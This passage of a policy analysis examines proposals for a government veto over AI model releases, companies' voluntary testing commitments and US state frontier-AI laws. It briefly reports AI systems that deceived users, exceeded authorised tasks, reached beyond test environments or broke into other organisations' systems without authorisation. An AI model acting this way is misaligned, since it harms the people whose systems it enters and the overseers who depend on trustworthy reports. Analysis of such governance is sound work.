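A president who could block a model could use that power to punish a company or reward its rival. Opponents of a veto gained a real example in June 2026, when the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes that American and British evaluators had reviewed one of them, Fable 5, before its release. In CEPA's view, the administration increased the pressure each time Anthropic refused a request.

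The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. Because the government had published no criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the original decision was political or whether officials had reversed it in response to new technical evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, considers export controls especially easy to abuse and objects to them on free speech grounds.

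Supporters of a veto draw a different lesson from the shutdown, which happened even though Congress had never given the administration a specific power to block AI models. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for a law that would bind this and future administrations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticised the shutdown but still thinks the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations.

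Two days after Anthropic published its framework, the US government forced it to shut down its latest models. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reports that the company disputed the decision but still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

However, a new law with good safeguards would add to the government's existing powers, not replace them. Anthropic's proposed limits would bind only the new agency, so an administration that expected to lose in court under the new law could use export controls again. To reduce the danger of abuse, Congress would also have to restrict the use of other laws to block models, or make the new procedure the only lawful way to block them.

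### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for a veto is strongest where punishment comes too late to prevent harm. *Certified Safe* opens with a 1937 disaster in which an American company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the bottles. They retrieved what was left, but more than 100 people had died.

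Inspectors can find the remaining bottles of a harmful product, but no order can recall every copy of an AI model once its developer has published the weights. Anyone can copy them, and each copy works as well as the original. A court can fine the developer, but the people who downloaded the model will still have it.

Many frontier developers, though, keep their weights private and let customers use the model only through their own servers, so they can turn it off. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes Anthropic doing this in June. For a hosted model, the government might reasonably allow the release, watch what happens, and order a withdrawal if a danger appears.

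Turning off a hosted model after release works for harms that build up slowly and visibly, but it is too late if a user has already obtained instructions for a biological weapon. A veto is therefore most useful for models with published weights and for hosted models that could enable a disaster quickly. Thieves could take the weights before release, and companies also use models internally, so Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for development as well as deployment.

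A harder objection is that an American veto may only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, because other developers could still reach it. *AI as Normal Technology* argued that licensing could gain a few years at most, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. It noted that training an image-recognition system to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) expects open models from around the world to approach today's frontier.

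Delaying a release could still be valuable. Lehane's article describes a limited period in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen their systems before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. A veto on general release could lengthen that period if trusted defenders still had access, as Anthropic intended with its restricted release of Mythos. The benefit would be smaller for biological weapons, because developing and distributing vaccines takes much longer than repairing software.

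### Who should have to prove what?

A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests the model failed and which worries its staff raised. If officials must prove that the model is dangerous, they need evidence that the developer mostly holds. Supporters of government approval therefore want the developer to show that the model is safe enough, which would give it a reason to investigate awkward results rather than ignore them.

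Opponents answer that nobody can prove a model is safe. Even if testers fail to break its safeguards in 1,000 attempts, somebody may succeed on the next one. Opponents can also point out that compulsory access to documents and models would reduce the information gap without a veto. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, an objection associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

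Access does not fully solve the problem, because a company can hand over everything officials request without telling them what to look for. *Certified Safe* argues that making a company's progress depend on approval encourages it to be open. But an approval rule needs a realistic standard of proof, such as reasonable assurance, because regulators who demanded certainty would reject every model.

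The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's framework divides it between the company and the agency. The company must obtain an independent evaluation and give the evaluator enough time and access. If it does not, the agency can act without any evidence that the model is dangerous. Once the evaluation is properly completed, the agency needs a finding of significant risk to act. A model with a thorough but inconclusive evaluation could therefore stay on the market, whereas a strict approval rule would prevent its release.

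### Pressure from competitors

A company that receives a bad test result may want to delay release but fear that a rival will release first. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. If both hold back their risky models, each earns 50. If only one releases, it takes 80 of the market but expects to pay 10 in damages, which leaves it with 70. If both release, each earns 50 and expects to pay 10 in damages, which leaves it with 40.

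| | Company B waits | Company B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company A waits | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 20, B earns 70 |
| Company A releases | A earns 70, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

Each company earns 20 more by releasing, whatever its rival does. So both release and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had waited. A veto that applied to both would let them be cautious without losing customers to each other.

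*Certified Safe* cites a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had slowed or stopped work before when the risk was unacceptable and would do so again. A company could do both at different times, which is one reason not to rely on its restraint.

Penalties could counter competitive pressure without a veto. In the example, a penalty of more than 20 for releasing a model with a bad result would make waiting the better choice if companies were certain they would be punished. If they thought the chance of punishment was only one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 80. A domestic veto can stop American companies from undercutting each other's caution, but it does nothing about the foreign rivals they would all still worry about.

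### OpenAI and Anthropic change places

OpenAI once wanted more government control than it does now. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes Sam Altman's May 2023 proposal to the Senate for an agency that would license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. OpenAI researchers also worked on Anderljung and colleagues' paper that year.

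By June 2026, OpenAI wanted a government evaluator that could not block a release. OpenAI argued in its blueprint that good evaluation needs several sources of knowledge instead of a single gatekeeper. That supports having several testers, but it does not settle who should make the final decision. Simple News Channel's *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report, quotes Lehane as saying that "first steps" had to come before further rules. By that account, OpenAI thought it was too early to discuss government approval of releases but had not ruled it out.

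In September, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company wanted Congress to require "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Such a requirement might have given the government a veto, but Lehane's article mentions a gate only as a step that OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra. Before wider use inside the company, Astra had to undergo an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This gate could delay Astra's internal deployment, and perhaps its release as a result, but OpenAI would make the decision. In Belfield's scheme, regulators could control the gate.

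OpenAI's position had changed since June. Lehane now called on governments to set "shared safety bars" for when AI development should slow or stop, and said safety should come first if it conflicted with faster progress. Congress could make such a bar legally binding without requiring a licence, but Lehane did not say who would judge whether a company had met it.

Anthropic moved in the other direction. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 the company could not tell exactly what form the risks would take and feared that early laws would impose pointless duties while missing the real dangers, so it supported transparency laws. He says Mythos's abilities in cyberattacks showed that the risks had arrived and that binding rules were now justified.

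Advocacy groups have mostly united around demands that stop short of a licence. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), 20 organisations and five individuals asked Congress to let the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before internal and external deployment, but did not explicitly request a licence or a veto. One signatory, the Future of Life Institute, had earlier endorsed tiered federal licensing in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. Signing the letter is consistent with that position, because the letter describes its demands as a minimum.

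### Facts and the risk of error

Several of these disagreements are about facts, so better evidence could change minds on both sides. Researchers can measure how well tests predict real harm, how quickly open models catch up, and whether new companies stop growing near a regulatory threshold. How officials would use a veto is harder to predict, but it would gradually become clear from their decisions.

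When evidence is incomplete, people who agree about it can still disagree about what to do. In the earlier example, a year of benefits was worth $10 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, so keeping the model off the market for a year makes sense if the chance of disaster is above 1%. Two people who accept these figures would both release a model with a risk of 0.1% and block one with a risk of 3%. But suppose the best tests show only that the risk is between 0.1% and 3%. One person might block the model until the developer shows that the risk is below 1%, while the other might allow it until the government shows that the risk is above 1%. They disagree about who should bear the consequences if the evidence proves misleading.

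When officials wrongly block a model, the losses fall on the developer, its customers and people the model would have helped. If a company wrongly releases a model, many of the victims may be people who never used it and had no say in the decision, and the company, which receives much of the profit, could not pay for a catastrophe. This is a good reason to let officials block a model that could cause harm that is both catastrophic and irreversible. The case for a veto is much weaker for models whose harms the company can stop and pay for.

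## How companies have kept voluntary promises to test

How much a testing mandate would add depends on what companies already do without one. American developers have made public promises about testing since July 2023. The leading developers do test their models, but outsiders often learn little about the results, and the companies mostly still decide for themselves what to do after a bad result.

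### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. The first was to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team new models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

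The July text left companies a lot of discretion. It applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not commit a company to testing a model that only matched its rivals'. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the text did not explain how red-teaming results would affect a release. A company could therefore find a serious problem and release the model anyway without breaking its promise. The text also did not settle whether senior managers had to see the results, or whether outside experts would test the final version of a model or an earlier one.

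*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which it divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had arranged external red-teaming. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

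The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Many of the low scorers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, do not train frontier models, so the overall average understates the record of the companies that a mandate would cover.

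The results for individual promises varied more than the results for companies:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities | 16 |
| Report uses for which a model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public safety information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk area on the White House list | 2 |
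| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Companies did best on the commitment to mark AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%. But half of them earned those points automatically because they made no models that generate images or sound, which added 13 percentage points to each of those companies' totals. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

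### What the scores can't show

Wang and colleagues could see only what companies chose to publish, and just one of the eight commitments required publication. A company that protects its weights well has good reason not to describe how, so the 17% may partly reflect secrecy. The method could also have scored companies too high, because the researchers relied on companies' own documents, left out leaks and press reports, and gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

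The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI might have red-teamed its models in 2024 without any commitment to the White House. And a yes-or-no score for red-teaming leaves out how hard the testers tried and what they found. The researchers recommended that future commitments define what counts as fulfilment and require each company to report what it has done, for example after six months.

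### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Companies made a more demanding promise in May 2024, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul. Sixteen signed at first, and four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits them to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to set their own thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The 2023 text had not tied the decision to release a model to the result of a risk assessment.

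The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists frameworks from 12 of the 20. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still counted eight companies that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. The leading American developers had all published frameworks, although xAI's was a draft.

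Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Commitments this vague are hard to break, so the lack of a proven breach is weak evidence that a company has behaved well.

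### Models released before their safety reports

The best-documented lapses are failures to publish. On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use its new model Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, but published no model card or information about safety tests. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Gemini's head of product explained on 3 April that Google considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported six days later that critics thought Google had broken its White House and Seoul promises.

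Google then published a model card, but an AI governance expert called it meagre. The company said it would release a fuller safety report only once per model family. It also said it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after the release. In August, according to Fortune (2025), 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments.

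Like Google, OpenAI and Meta published limited safety information that spring. Fortune reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a technical safety report, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but safety experts criticised it for lacking detail.

The companies may still have run their tests. Google, for example, may have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro thoroughly and been slow to write up the results. But for the first weeks after the release, outsiders could not tell whether it had, and a safety report published after a release is of little use in challenging it. Google and OpenAI also justified themselves with labels they had applied to their own models. A law that let developers decide which releases were experimental, or which models were at the frontier, would let them justify themselves in the same way.

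### Testing agreements with the government

Companies' cooperation with government testers has grown. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI in August 2024. In the study by Wang and colleagues, they were the only two companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

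Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. This helps testers find dangerous abilities that a model's refusals could otherwise hide.

No federal law requires developers to continue any of this. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described the companies' closer relations with testing bodies as part of an attempt to avoid strict American and British rules. If that is right, companies cooperate partly because of the threat of regulation, and they might lose interest once the threat is gone.

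### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The promise to stop after a bad result has proved harder to keep than the promise to test. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed Anthropic to pause a model's development and deployment if the model was about to cross one of its capability thresholds before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

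Anthropic (2026) wrote when it announced the change that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher thresholds. One executive told Time, in an interview quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

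The old promise had been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have had to take on heavy burdens or even pause. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

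Anthropic kept testing and kept its existing safeguards. It promised a public report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including internal models if it judges they add significant risk. But it decides what to redact, and the policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blamed its competitors for the change should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic did so in June, when it proposed letting a government agency block models.

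### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI provided the best recent evidence for voluntary testing. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

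A leading developer tested a model, disliked the result and gave up a launch, although no American licensing law required it to. This is hard to reconcile with the view that competition always forces companies to release their models. But it is only one case, and outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether earlier models had passed narrowly.

OpenAI also had business reasons to hold the model back. Few customers want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had already had to disclose an incident in which its models reached beyond their test environment. A company has less business reason to hold back a model over a danger that ordinary customers would never notice, such as an ability to help someone make a pathogen. The Astra decision is therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do after a bad result on a biology test.

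### The accord of September 2026

The day after the Reuters report, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
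- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The first layer includes making sure models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not among the six signatories.

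The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

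These promises are more precise than those of 2023, and it will be easier to tell whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has advanced safety research. But Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a date faces no penalty, and Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet all three December deadlines before an auditor had examined any model. None of the dated commitments requires the company to publish what the auditor finds.

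### How far commercial interest explains the record

Companies measure what their models can do without being told to. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues reported capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since high scores help advertise a model. The larger developers also red-team their models. When MIT Technology Review surveyed the first seven signatories in 2024, it found more evidence of red-teaming and safety research than of information sharing and public reporting.

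Companies have a much weaker record of testing for the full range of risks, reporting results by launch, and giving outsiders early access. This work takes time, can produce bad news, and mostly benefits people who are not customers. Commercial interest explains this pattern reasonably well, and it is also consistent with Google's decision to launch Gemini 2.5 Pro without waiting for a model card.

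Self-interest does not explain every score. Companies have strong reasons to protect their model weights, which are among their most valuable property, yet this commitment had the lowest score. That is probably because companies keep their security measures secret. Secrecy makes it harder to explain the results on rewards for reporting flaws, because these rewards work better when more people know about them. Eight of the 16 companies had no public evidence of offering any that met the commitment.

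Fear of governments and courts also gives companies a reason to keep their promises. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies take promises more seriously when officials and the public are watching. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that began as a promise can become part of the legal standard of care. But Wildeford warns that a company can withdraw a promise at any time, often with few consequences. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the pledge in 2025, citing competition.

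A law that only required frontier developers to run capability tests would therefore change little at the leading companies. It would change more if it also specified which risks the tests had to cover, required companies to finish testing before release, and gave outsiders access to the results.

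## Laws that hold companies to their own promises

The narrowest kind of testing mandate lets each developer choose its own tests and makes it illegal to skip them. Lawmakers can write such a law in three ways:

- They can turn an existing pledge, such as the Seoul commitments, into law. Every company the law covers then has the same duties.
- They can require each developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leave the contents to the company. Each developer then owes only what it has written.
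- They can require a framework that covers a list of subjects. The developer must address every subject, but it still decides what to promise on each.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with a list of subjects. Britain planned to turn existing pledges into law but made much less progress.

### Britain's plan for binding agreements

The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. But by June 2025 ministers were considering a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, and they still had not published one by the end of that year.

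A bill to make these pledges binding would have been hard to write, because companies sign pledges expecting to interpret the wording themselves. The Seoul text lets each company decide which risks are intolerable. If Parliament had copied that text into law, a judge would have needed a company's thresholds to decide whether the company had broken the law, and several signatories had never published any. Parliament would also have had to decide whether to bind companies that had never signed. A workable law would probably have had to require companies to publish their frameworks, as the American states did.

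### What California requires

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of them must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Five of these bear directly on testing:

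- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe
- the safeguards it applies after assessing a model
- how it reviews assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- the risks from internal use, including from models that get around oversight

The other five are technical standards, updates to the framework, protection of model weights, safety incidents and internal governance.

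SB 53 requires a developer to test its models only as far as the developer's own framework commits it to, and prescribes no tests itself. When the developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part. If the framework does not include a biological test, the developer has no results from one to publish. The developer also decides whether to use outside testers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the clause on third parties "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

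SB 53 does remove the excuses that Google and OpenAI used in the spring of 2025, that a release was only experimental or that a model was not at the frontier. A developer must publish its report by the time it makes a frontier model available to third parties, unless they receive the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, regardless of what the developer calls it.

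A large developer breaks the law if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith
- fails to report a critical safety incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone
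- fails to follow its own framework

The penalty depends on the seriousness of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a short report with each model, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

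Outsiders can rarely tell that a company has skipped a test it promised to run, so an engineer who knows may be the only person able to report it. SB 53 therefore protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law.

### How New York and Illinois differ

Many descriptions of New York's RAISE Act are out of date. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), replaced that text and does not include the ban.

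Lawmakers weakened the act in other ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. They also removed an outside audit requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

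New York's final act closely follows California's. The text introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) has the same ten subjects and the same four kinds of breach. But it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California's act only requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. An attorney general could use New York's wording to challenge a vague framework in court.

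New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires registration rather than a licence. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying its share of the office's costs.

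Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which the Senate adopted in May, uses California's ten subjects and New York's penalties, and makes Illinois the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin on 1 January 2028.

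The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The report must explain any material departure and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor does not have to test the model. A developer breaks the law if it fails to have the audit done, but a critical report brings no automatic penalty because the attorney general would still have to sue.

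### The same duty in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would create a similar duty in federal law. Within a year of enactment, a large frontier developer would have to publish a framework and comply with it, and it would have to hire an outsider every year to check its compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft by the same sponsors, in which licensed verifiers would have checked every large developer's compliance and the adequacy of its safeguards. Under the July text, all large developers would undergo the compliance audit, but only the very largest would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

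The bill's definition of a large developer would cover some companies that the states exempt. It applies to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over three years. A heavily funded start-up with few customers could meet both conditions and still fall far below the states' revenue threshold.

Enforcement would be stronger as well. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The comparison with state laws is not entirely simple because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, they do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. The federal bill would also let the attorney general ask a court to order compliance. If a company had promised to halt a release after a certain test result, a judge could order it to keep that promise instead of letting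 it pay a fine and carry on.

However, the bill restricts false statements less than the state laws do. It forbids only knowing falsehoods in the report that accompanies a model. A misleading claim elsewhere about following the framework could break California's law without breaking this part of the bill. This would matter if the bill passed, because its sponsors also want it to displace the three state laws, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

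| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of framework duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Not enacted |
| What a large developer must write | Framework on ten subjects; report with each model | The same, with more detail in the framework | The same as California | Framework on nine subjects; report with each model |
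| What it must test | What its framework promises | What its framework promises | What its framework promises | What its framework promises, subject to federal minimum requirements for frameworks |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking its framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

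### Enforcement so far

Only California has had a framework law in force during 2026, so the record is short. In one early dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had broken California's law, SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required those safeguards for any model with high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that they were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied.

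OpenAI's framework is fairly specific, but its meaning was still open to argument. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that a company had misread its own document. The company could also remove the ambiguity by writing its preferred reading into the next revision.

The public may learn little about other possible breaches, because California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, but only in anonymised and combined form.

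### Should the law stop at what companies have promised?

Supporters of a narrow mandate can argue that companies' promises are feasible, that the people who wrote them know most about the technology, and that the industry has already accepted them. Enforcing these promises would also take few expert officials, because the attorney general would compare what a company wrote with what it did, without having to decide how dangerous a model is. Developers could improve their tests as the science changed, without waiting for new regulations.

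Promises are a reasonable guide to what companies can do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying the requirements largely matched its existing practices. But companies sometimes promise too much, as Anthropic concluded in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. They can also promise too little, because a company may leave a test out of its framework if the test is slow, expensive or likely to produce bad news. CAISI's agreements allow developers to supply models with their safeguards removed, so testing such models is feasible even if a framework doesn't mention it.

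Developers know their own models best, but government scientists may understand the potential harm much better, for example to a power grid or from a pathogen. Knowing a model well also doesn't ensure that a company will write strict rules for itself. The people who draft its framework know which tests the next model might fail, and their company would lose money if it did, so they could use their expertise to write a convenient promise instead of a demanding one.

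The claim that companies have already accepted these duties is the weakest of the three. A company can later withdraw a voluntary promise. When Illinois asked companies to let auditors check them against their own standards, the technology industry lobbied fiercely against it, though Anthropic did not join in, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Acceptance also varies between companies. California's legislators found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A law based only on promises would require the least of the companies that had promised the least.

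### Two developers under the same law

Suppose that two large developers, A and B, finish equally capable models. A's framework lists five tests that it will run before every release:

- a study of whether the model helps novices with a laboratory task
- a simulated cyberattack
- a test of how well the model can do AI research
- a test for deceptive behaviour
- a month of attempts to break its safeguards

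A also promises to halt the release if the model raises the novices' success rate by more than 20 percentage points. B's framework covers the same ten subjects, but B promises only "appropriate testing", with thresholds that it will set case by case.

| What the developer does | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the study of novices with a short quiz | Breach | Probably no breach |
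| Finds that novices' success rises by 25 points, and releases the model | Breach | Probably no breach |
| Runs no tests at all | Breach | Probably a breach |
| Says it ran a test that it skipped | Breach | Breach |
| Releases the model without the required report | Breach | Breach |

B can break the law by lying, failing to report or doing nothing. Only A clearly risks breaking it by releasing a model after a bad result, and the decision to release matters most for public safety. New York's attorney general might argue that "appropriate testing" does not describe anything in detail. Even if a court agreed, B might only have to describe its quiz more fully.

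A compliance audit could make the company with the stricter framework look worse. If A ran only four of the five tests it promised, the auditor would report a material departure from A's framework. B could run one quiz, call it appropriate and receive a clean report. A customer who read only the two summaries might conclude that B was the safer developer.

Suppose A would earn $5 million a day from its model and a halt would last 60 days. Keeping the promise would cost A $300 million. If it released the model anyway and a California court counted one violation, the penalty would be at most $1 million. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily rule, 60 days of violation could cost $60 million. In either case, A would save money by breaking its promise, unless a federal court ordered it to stop.

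These costs also affect whether A keeps the promise at its next revision. Suppose A sees a 10% chance each year that one of its models will cross the threshold. If courts reliably enforced the halt, the promise would cost A an expected $30 million a year (10% of $300 million), giving A a strong reason to delete it. If the only sanction were a $1 million fine, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year, and A could leave the promise in place because it could afford to break it. Stronger enforcement therefore makes existing promises more reliable but gives companies more reason to weaken them.

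A might change "we will run these five tests" to "we will run tests such as these", and "we will halt" to "we will consider a delay". B would probably keep its wording, since each specific promise it added would give it another way to break the law. The two frameworks would become more alike, mainly because A's would become weaker.

The calculation leaves out A's reputation, its staff's opinions and possible lawsuits after an accident. Any of these could outweigh $30 million a year for a company that sells itself as careful, and might lead A to keep its promise even without the law.

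### Keeping promises from shrinking

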